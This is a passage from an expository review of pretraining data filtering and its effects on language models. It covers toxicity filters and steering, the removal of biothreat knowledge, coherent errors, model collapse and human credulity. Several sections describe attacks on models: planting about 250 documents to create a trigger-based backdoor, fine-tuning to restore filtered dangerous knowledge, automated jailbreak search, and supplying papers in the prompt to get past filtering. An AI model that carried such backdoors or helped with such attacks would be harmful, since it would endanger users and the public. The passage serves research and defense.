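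They then tested seven filters on English pages from the August 2024 crawl. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each and used a database of 10.8 million people to find named individuals and look up their gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their table covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The figures are the share of mentions each filter removed.

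| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad words" list from C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
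| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages linked on Reddit as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

They conclude that filters against harmful text systematically make women less visible in training data. Nearly every comparison in the first five rows supports this, but the effect is small. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and the "bad words" list, which has the largest effect of the five, lowers that to about 21.2%. The quality classifiers remove far more text and proportionally more mentions of men, so the one based on Reddit links raises women's share to about 24.7%.

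The effect on some people was larger than the average. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although this is not one of the five most common occupations in the whole group. Among post-colonial women, models were one of the five most affected occupations. For men, the occupations in the removed sentences were similar to those in the full sample. A word list removes any sentence that contains one of its terms, even if the sentence only describes someone's work.

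The choice of toxicity filter also affects which text is removed. Profanity-check marked only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText toxicity classifier marked as harmful, so two developers could both truthfully say they had removed toxic text but have removed mostly different sentences.

The study counts people mentioned in the text, who may have little in common with its writers. It covers only people well known enough to be in the database, which contains more men than women and more Westerners than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train any models and leave the effect on model behaviour for later work. There is decent evidence that filters treat groups differently, but much less evidence about how much worse this makes models work for those groups.

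### Producing toxic text and recognising it

The effect of toxicity filters on models is better documented. Longpre and colleagues scored the toxicity of every document in C4 from 0 to 1 using Perspective, a classifier trained on people's ratings of comments on online forums. They removed documents that scored above various limits and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset. They then measured how often the models produced toxic text, partly with prompts designed to draw it out, and how well the models recognised it after fine-tuning on examples. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

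| Text removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

Longpre and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reducing toxic output and keeping the ability to recognise toxic text. The trade-off is quite favourable at first. Removing everything scored above 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. Performance on unrelated questions also fell by 2%, possibly because the filter left less text to learn from.

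The strictest filter harmed recognition more, nearly all of it on DynaHate, a family of tests made up of examples written to fool classifiers. On the later of the two DynaHate sets, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen, a large machine-written set of hateful and harmless statements about minorities, accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. A model that has seen little abuse apparently still recognises ordinary abuse after some fine-tuning, but has trouble when the abuse is disguised. This would matter to a company using the model to moderate a forum, where people have a reason to disguise what they write.

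Quality filtering had the opposite effect on toxic output, raising it by 7% to 11%. Stranisci and Hardmeier provide a possible reason. Their quality classifier based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had marked as harmful, so the harmful share of the remaining text was about a quarter higher than before. The rise was much smaller when Wikipedia was the reference set. Longpre and colleagues' classifier relied partly on Wikipedia, so keeping more of the harmful text may explain only part of the increase. It also doesn't explain why removing the *best*-scoring text raised toxic output by 9.7%.

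### Keeping toxic text in order to control it

Developers now usually train a language model to be helpful and polite after pretraining, so the toxicity that matters to users is what remains after this further training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this changes the case for filtering out toxic text. A model pretrained on plenty of toxic text may represent toxicity more clearly, which makes it easier to suppress.

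Their argument starts from how a model represents concepts. Inside a model, each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and some concepts share part of their direction with others. If v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1, its *entanglement* is

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

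An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another one or is exactly opposite to it. If toxicity is heavily entangled with a subject such as anger or medicine, pushing a model away from toxicity will also disturb how it writes about that subject.

Li and colleagues first tested this on a very small model, which had to represent 12 artificial features in 4 dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the average entanglement can't fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)), which is 0.43 here. The common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled, but its entanglement dropped towards 0.8 as the researchers added examples of it.

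They then trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of C4, adding text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25%. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a shortage of it can't explain the results. Simple classifiers were better at detecting toxicity from the internal activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from those of the model trained without it. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but a few parts of the network improved noticeably.

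Such parts are useful for *steering*, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Li and colleagues steered the 30 best places in each model at three strengths. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering damaged the model.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
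|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, as expected from Longpre and colleagues' results. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every steering strength. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one.

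Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because the same steering also damages the 4chan model more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, and its perplexity from 14 to about 25. It is fairer to compare settings that give nearly the same loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering of the 4chan model beats medium steering of the clean one on both tests and on loss, though only just on RealToxicityPrompts. Simply instructing the clean model to be respectful gave a lower loss, 2.62, so Li and colleagues go too far in saying that weak steering of the 4chan model kept the lowest loss of the methods they compared.

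Better evidence comes from a more common treatment, *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After this treatment, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model trained on data with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same loss (2.73 against 2.71). After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the 4chan model's advantage was much smaller, about two points on each test.

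The researchers also attacked four models with a program that searches for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, about 80% of 200 attempts succeeded on both the clean model and the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference is 15 attempts out of 200 and could easily be chance. The 4chan model's loss was also much higher under strong steering, so some attacks may have failed because the model had become worse at writing anything.

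The experiments used small models trained on little text, so the 10% figure is not a recommendation. They show that a filter can improve a developer's test results for the pretrained model but worsen them for the finished one. The results apply best to a company that keeps control of its model. If it releases the *weights* (the model's parameters), anyone can run the model without steering, and that version scores 49.5 instead of 41.4. Further training is harder to remove than steering, but people with the weights can often undo that too.

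### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers filter training data so that a model never learns certain facts. A model that can describe how to make a pathogen more dangerous is a risk even if it writes politely, and if its weights are public, the developer cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering could produce lasting ignorance of this kind.

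The researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the final stage, they tried a weaker filter that passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which processed their full text. It classified nearly half of them as harmless, so the strong filter must have removed a lot of harmless biology documents. Filtering with both steps took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

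The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions designed as a safe proxy for it. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model judged each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

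They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the threat-related documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it, because suppressed knowledge is easier to bring back than new knowledge is to teach. Earlier methods of suppression had typically failed within several hundred steps. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

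The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined group could run it for much longer. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good training material would be the main obstacle. The public documents and questions used in the study cost over $200,000 to assemble, and a truly dangerous collection would take more expertise to put together.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and gave the models each question with the summary it was based on. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. A person who already has the relevant document, or who connects the model to a search engine, can easily get around the filter. Someone who can search for the document could also read it without the model, which limits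 how much the model adds. The model might still explain a paper that the person could not follow alone.

Training a model to scramble its own processing of threat-related text prevented it from using such summaries, and this training combined well with filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document.

The same kind of filtering gives much weaker protection against bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* also examined models from another project, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content in general. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still elicit it. The paper's explanation is that technical help requires specific knowledge and abuse does not. This also fits the results of Li and colleagues, who studied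 a tendency rather than a body of facts. However, the explanation rests on a handful of studies with fairly small models.

Vaccine researchers need some of the same facts as people who want to cause an epidemic. Because a model can use information in its prompt, a company that runs its model on its own servers could train it without those facts, keep the relevant papers in a separate database, and let the model consult them only for users the company trusts.

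## False, planted and machine-written text in the training data

A developer who wants to keep dangerous biology out of a model can search the training data for technical terms. A word search can't pick out false claims, because a false claim uses much the same words as the true one it contradicts.

False claims also affect a model differently from spam, because they change its answers to questions people ask. On the weighted-vote account given by Mohri and colleagues, the honey spam mainly affects what the model writes after "best raw honey buy cheap honey online", which hardly anyone will ask a chatbot to continue. The hoax affects whether the model tells a parent that a newborn may eat honey.

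### Random mistakes

A model can learn from data with many wrong labels if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. A network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still identified 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

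This is possible because the correct label is still slightly more common than any wrong one. With ten digits to choose from, about 10 of every 100 random labels are right by chance. If pictures of a 7 get 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels are "7", and each of the nine wrong digits accounts for about 10. A network can detect this small difference if it has enough examples. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them by 10 to 1, and about 10,000 when the ratio was 50 to 1.

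When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the random labels towards particular wrong digits, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. They also added pictures of pure visual noise with random labels. These did no noticeable harm in any amount, whereas mislabelled photographs from CIFAR-10 itself did. The noise is like spam in that nothing in the test looks like it.

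Rolnick and colleagues assumed that mistakes come from a random process rather than an adversary, which is not true of a hoax copied across many websites.

### Mistakes that follow a rule

A *coherent error* is a falsehood that follows the same rule throughout the data. In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on contradictory solutions to mathematical problems to compare coherent errors with random ones.

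One problem of this kind is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The right answer is 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. A coherent error might come from multiplying only the first term in the brackets, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. That gives 2x + 5 here, and the same false rule gives a wrong answer to every similar problem. Each of the 5,000 problems in the main experiment appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so correct solutions were no more frequent than incorrect ones.

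The usual test for such a preference compares the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that a model can pass this test without preferring the truth. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the right answer and half to wrong ones, matching their shares in the training data. If the error can take 12 forms, about the average in his experiment, and the model cannot predict which will appear, each wrong answer gets 0.5 / 12, or about 0.042. The right answer is then 12 times as probable as each wrong one (N times, if there are N possible errors), so the model passes every comparison.

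His own measure adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible errors)

For the model just described, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.042), or about 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. The table gives the results on both measures.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs in which the right answer was more probable | Random errors: share for the right answer | Coherent errors: share for the right answer |
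|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points more than it would with no preference. On the pairwise test, the same model scored 37 points above chance, about four times that margin. On a second set of problems, the right answer's share was 59.4% at this size.

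The smaller models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in training, and the new measure counts these as wrong, so their low shares do not mean that they preferred errors. Krestnikov estimated how much this spread lowers the share by using models trained on error-free text. The right answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million.

The models showed no preference for the right answer over coherent errors at any size. The shares in the last column are slightly below 50% because the coherent wrong answers were a little shorter on average, and shorter answers tend to get more probability. Among answers of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model's share was 49.3%.

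The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The right answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% against coherent ones. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme in which France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in 46 to 49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

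When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models usually favoured the false answer. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong.

Even a model with no preference for truth can benefit when errors are scattered. Suppose 100 pages give a minimum age for eating honey, and 50 of them correctly give 12 months. If the other 50 are spread evenly over ten ages, each wrong age appears on only five pages, and a model that always gives its most probable answer will be right. If the other 50 all give six months, the two answers tie. In Krestnikov's experiments, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Part of that gap may come from random errors being split among many wrong answers, but users would notice the gap whatever its cause.

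### The compression explanation

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to compression, an explanation he no longer claims to have established. A model with a lower loss could store its training text in a shorter code, so training is in a sense a search for compact descriptions. The rules of algebra describe thousands of correct answers compactly, but a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. A coherent false rule can be about as compact as the true one, which would explain why models do not reject it. If this is right, models should also favour the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated.

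Krestnikov tested the prediction in two ways, and neither test supported it. In the first, he used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. The right answer won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. This was the main evidence in an earlier version of the paper. However, the extra rules had only divided the wrong answers into more forms. The share of probability on the right answer was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

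The second test used a single false rule that added an offset to the first multiplication in each problem. The model had to learn a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 offsets, so a larger table made the rule longer but no less consistent. The share for the right answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew when compared only with the one wrong answer in the training data. It went from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with all the wrong answers the rule could produce.

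The version with one offset is an exception to the main result, because its error is coherent but the models still favoured the right answer at every size. Krestnikov notes that this rule leaves the rest of each solution correct, but he has no measurements that explain the exception. It is therefore unclear which features of a false rule determine whether a model accepts it.

In a later experiment, he kept the same range of possible errors but used one digit of the problem to determine which error appeared, so that the model could learn to predict it. The share for the right answer fell to between 43% and 45% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. This suggests that predictability matters more than complexity, but the share might also have fallen because the models were less confident about the mathematics in general. The right answer was still more probable than the particular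 error in the training data.

These are small models trained on artificial problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. The result still matters for filtering because it suggests that a model may reject some scattered mistakes on its own but can't be relied on to reject a falsehood that many pages state in the same way. The share of probability a model gives to a falsehood also doesn't show whether it would keep asserting the falsehood when challenged. Researchers have studied that mainly by implanting false claims through fine-tuning.

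### Planted text

People can also deliberately put harmful text on the web, hoping that developers will train on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this text is needed to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In their main experiments, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

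Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor, and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the share of planted text had determined success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

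The clean text may have offered so little protection because it did not contain the trigger. No other document showed what should follow that phrase, so the planted ones had no competition. A backdoor resembles spam in that both add text about something users don't normally ask, but the attacker intends to use the trigger. A false claim about honey has to compete with every page that gives the correct advice, so the number of documents needed to change a model's answer may grow with the number of correct pages, as Krestnikov's results for unequal numbers of right and wrong solutions would suggest.

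Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors introduced during pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a helpful, safe chatbot, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

If a fixed number of planted documents is enough to compromise a model, developers should judge a filter by how many it leaves behind rather than by the percentage it removes. A filter that removes 70% of 1,000 planted documents leaves 300, which is more than enough in these experiments. One that removes 95% leaves 50, which is probably too few.

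### Medical misinformation

Even tiny amounts of planted falsehood about real subjects can also affect a model. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an entry in a US government digest, summarises an experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They added medical misinformation to the Pile, the collection Longpre and colleagues also used, and trained models on it.

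The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of three medical topics with misinformation. The models then produced more misinformation on that topic and, according to the technology news site TechSpot, more harmful content on unrelated medical subjects too. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers still rose by 4.8% when only 0.001% of the training data was misinformation. Scores on standard tests did not change. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers at this level contained incorrect information. The increase is more informative than the total, because models make medical mistakes even without planted misinformation.

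At that level, other text on the same topic must have heavily outnumbered the planted text, by about 1,000 to 1 if the topic made up just 1% of the Pile. This seems to conflict with the idea that correct pages compete with false ones. One possible explanation is that most pages about a medical topic do not address any particular false claim. Thousands of pages about honey could discuss beekeeping or recipes without mentioning babies, and would do little to contradict the hoax.

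The standard tests did not detect the damage, so a developer comparing filters by test scores would have missed it too. Alber and colleagues therefore built a program that checks a trained model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it detected 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre. About a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless.

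### Which filters would catch false text

The filters that developers normally run on web pages would probably let a well-written hoax through. A perplexity filter may catch unnatural text, including some of the text that produces backdoors, but not fluent misinformation.

Deduplication gives limited protection. If a hundred websites copy the honey hoax word for word, removing ninety-nine copies makes it count for less in training. But deduplication misses reworded copies, and it also removes copies of correct pages.

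A developer could find many scattered mistakes by looking for claims on which pages disagree, since each mistake conflicts with most other pages on the subject. But models seem best able to tolerate mistakes of this kind. Coordinated falsehoods agree with one another, and Krestnikov warns that they would escape a filter based on diversity.

Relying on trusted sources also has limits. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. They also cite an attack in which the unwanted response never appeared in the training data, so a filter searching for that response would find nothing. They suggest combining data filtering with tests for backdoors in the trained model.

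The most direct approach is to check the claims on each page with a language model or against a database. Like grading pages for accuracy, this works best against well-known falsehoods. Checking every claim in trillions of tokens would also take an enormous amount of computing. A developer could reduce this by checking only pages on subjects where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. This may be enough for most such subjects, because Mohri and colleagues found that pages supporting the correct answer greatly outnumbered those refuting it in the four subjects they checked.

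### Training on the output of other models

Machine-written text can contain falsehoods, but researchers have worried more about what it leaves out. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem called *model collapse*. If each new model trains on text from the previous one, rare content gradually disappears, and eventually the output no longer resembles the original text.

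*A Tale of Tails* (2024) summarises two reasons, identified in earlier work, why machine-written text differs from the text a model was trained on. A limited sample of text misses some rare content, and no model fits its training data perfectly. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that programs usually favour the more probable words when generating text, so even a perfect model's output would contain too much common content.

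*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling problem with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and then make a new die that lands on each number as often as it came up in those rolls. The chance of never rolling a 2 is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and if that happens the new die can never land on 2. The chance that at least one of the six numbers disappears is about 73%. Repeating the process can remove more numbers but can never bring one back.

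Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that simple statistical models of text lose a word after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred five times would disappear about 100 times as fast as one that occurred 500 times. Information that only a few people write down, such as how a home remedy turned out, would therefore be among the first to disappear.

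These results depend on each round of machine-written text replacing the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that text on the web accumulates instead. They trained language models with between 9 million and 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size to train the next model. Loss on the original kind of story rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the original stories and added each new collection.

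The second group of models had more text to train on, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also trained models on equally large collections of stories from only the latest model. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

They explain the result with a simpler kind of model whose errors are easy to calculate. If new data replaces old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If data accumulates, round i adds at most 1/i² of that amount, because each round's output is a smaller share of all the data. The total therefore never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's error, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. If each model instead trains on a growing amount of text that comes only from its predecessor, round i adds about 1/i of that amount.

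| How the training data changes | Error after 10 rounds (first model = 1) | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New text replaces old text | 10 | 100 |
| Growing amount of text from the latest model only | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| New text added to all earlier text | at most 1.5 | at most 1.6 |

Keeping the original text prevented the decline in these experiments, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written that text, TinyStories. The experiments therefore don't quite test the value of keeping human text, though doing so seems sensible. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

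*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data may avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained only on real data. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, found in a statistical model of language that collapse was unavoidable with machine-written text alone. For a mixture of human and machine-written text, they estimated the amount of machine-written text below which a developer can avoid collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a second remedy, adding new human text in every round.

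More recent work generally treats collapse as less of a threat than it first seemed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses arguing that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. Some developers seek out machine-written text, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on such text. However, most research has studied models that train on their own output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that little work has examined the long-term effects of models learning from one another, as they do when they train on web pages.

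### Detecting machine-written text

A developer who wants to limit machine-written text must first find it. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes using a detector for this, and studies models repeatedly fine-tuned on their own continuations of human-written passages. One possible signal, described in *ForTIFAI*, is that a model predicts its own output with much more confidence than it predicts unfamiliar text.

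The same signal could make an ordinary perplexity filter harmful. High confidence means low perplexity, so a filter that keeps low-perplexity pages will tend to favour text from models like the one it uses. Some quality classifiers may have a similar bias. The reference set for DCLM-Baseline consists largely of machine-written answers, so its classifier probably gives high scores to web pages that read like chatbot answers.

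As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of a pool of text is machine-written, and that a filter keeps 10% of the machine-written text but only 2% of the rest. About 36% of the filtered text is then machine-written. A developer who wanted to keep plenty of human text would have to check its share after filtering as well as before.

Detecting machine-written text also doesn't establish whether it is true. A perfect detector would keep the honey hoax if a person wrote it and discard an accurate page on infant botulism written by a model. The more worrying mistakes in machine-written text are those that one popular model makes consistently. If thousands of websites publish its answers, the same false claim will appear on all of them, often in different words, so deduplication would miss most of these pages. A model trained on them would be learning from a consistent error that nobody had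 planted.

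## Do people believe what they are told by default?

Like language models, people can come across the same false claim on many pages. Descartes and Spinoza disagreed about whether people believe a claim before they have checked it. In Descartes's view, a parent could understand the honey hoax without deciding whether it was true. In Spinoza's view, she would believe it as soon as she understood it, and would then have to undo the belief. Psychologists began testing these views around 1990 and still disagree about the results.

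### Credulity, gullibility, trust and truth bias

*Credulity* means accepting a claim before weighing the evidence, whether or not the claim is true and however long the belief lasts. A parent who believes a hoax for half a second and then rejects it has been credulous, though nobody would say that the hoax had fooled her.

*Gullibility* is the disposition to accept false claims despite signs that they are false. A credulous person with honest and well-informed friends may hold very few false beliefs. Someone who isn't credulous can still be gullible. He might study a fraudulent investment for weeks, weigh the evidence badly, and buy it.

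*Trust* is reliance on a particular person or source, and it can be based on good evidence. A parent might trust her doctor about honey because the doctor has been right about other things.

*Truth bias* is a tendency to call statements true more often than they are true. This pattern in people's answers does not by itself show that they believe the statements. Suppose that half of 100 statements are true, and that a woman recognises 40 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. She doesn't know about the other 20 and guesses "true" each time. She has then called 60 statements true, a truth bias of ten percentage points, although she believes none of the false ones.

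### Two models of belief

Descartes thought that having an idea and assenting to it are separate acts, and that people can obviously give or withhold their assent at will. Spinoza denied that the two are separate. He wrote that "will and understanding are one and the same" (quoted in the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*), and modern readers take him to mean that people initially believe everything they understand. In his own example, someone who imagined a winged horse, and had no other idea that ruled it out, would take it to exist.

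Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, turned the two views into models of how memory records whether a claim is true. They compared the models to two libraries in which most of the books are non-fiction. In the Cartesian library, the librarian reads each new book and tags fiction red and non-fiction blue, so a book with no tag is one she hasn't read. In the Spinozan library, she tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work, but a novel she hasn't read yet looks exactly like non-fiction.

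Once both librarians have read every book, they give the same answers. To tell them apart, someone has to add a new novel to each library and ask the librarian about it before she can read it. The Cartesian librarian will say that she doesn't know, while the Spinozan one will say that it is non-fiction. The equivalent experiment on people is to interrupt them before they have finished assessing a statement.

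| Statement | Cartesian model, after an interruption | Spinozan model, after an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True | Undecided, so harder to identify later | Already recorded as true, so no harder to identify |
| False | Undecided, so harder to identify later | Still recorded as true, so easy to mistake for a true one |

The prediction about true statements matters as much as the one about false statements, because if interruption merely made people say "true" more often, they would do worse on false statements but better on true ones.

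### Invented words, false smiles and furry glarks

In the first experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, 35 students thought they were learning Hopi words. A computer showed them 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. The words were nonsense, so the students could not check the sentences against what they knew. After a pause of two or ten seconds, the word "true" or "false" appeared on most trials. Sometimes a tone interrupted the student three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible.

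The students then answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" with "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen". The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two.

| Label | Interrupted | Correct answer | True and false reversed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True | Yes | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False | No | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| False | Yes | 35% | 33% | 32% |

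Interruption made the students much worse at identifying false sentences but hardly affected how well they identified true ones, as the Spinozan model predicts. However, the model also implies that nearly all of the lost correct answers about false sentences should have become "true", and only 12 of the 20 points did. The share of sentences that students mistook for ones they had never seen barely changed, so most of the other 8 points probably went to "no information", the answer the Cartesian model predicts.

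This is a small amount of data to draw conclusions from. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the 35% is a share of at most 70 answers, and the 20-point fall is about 14 answers.

Gilbert and colleagues considered whether the students had guessed "true" when they were unsure. The test included nine sentences that the students had never seen. When they wrongly claimed to recognise one, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%). They also took no longer over sentences that the tone had interrupted, whereas one would expect unsure students to take longer. This is decent evidence against guessing, although never having seen a sentence is not quite the same as having missed its label.

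The second experiment tested whether a warning helps people reject false claims. If accepting claims is only a sensible habit, people who know in advance that a claim is false should be able to record it as false from the start. Gilbert and colleagues showed women 16 video clips of smiling men and labelled each man's happiness as true or false, either just before or just after his face appeared. On some trials the women also had to identify a tone as high or low. Later they saw eight of the faces again and decided whether each man had really been happy.

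Interruption lowered correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35%, while correct answers about genuine smiles rose from 60% to 65%. The effect was about the same whether the label came before or after the face, which Gilbert and colleagues took as a sign that people cannot easily control their initial acceptance.

The comparison between early and late labels is weak. Only 18 women provided usable data, and each saw one interrupted false smile with the label first and one with the label last. With only 18 answers in each condition, an early label could have helped a fair amount without producing a detectable difference.

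Guessing could also explain the main result. There were only two possible answers, so the women, who identified 35% of the false smiles correctly, called the other 65% genuine. They also called 65% of the genuine smiles genuine, so interruption seems to have completely removed the effect of the labels. On the Spinozan model, this is because the women had recorded every smile as genuine. But they would have produced the same figures if they had no idea and guessed "genuine" about two times in three, which is a reasonable guess about a man who is smiling.

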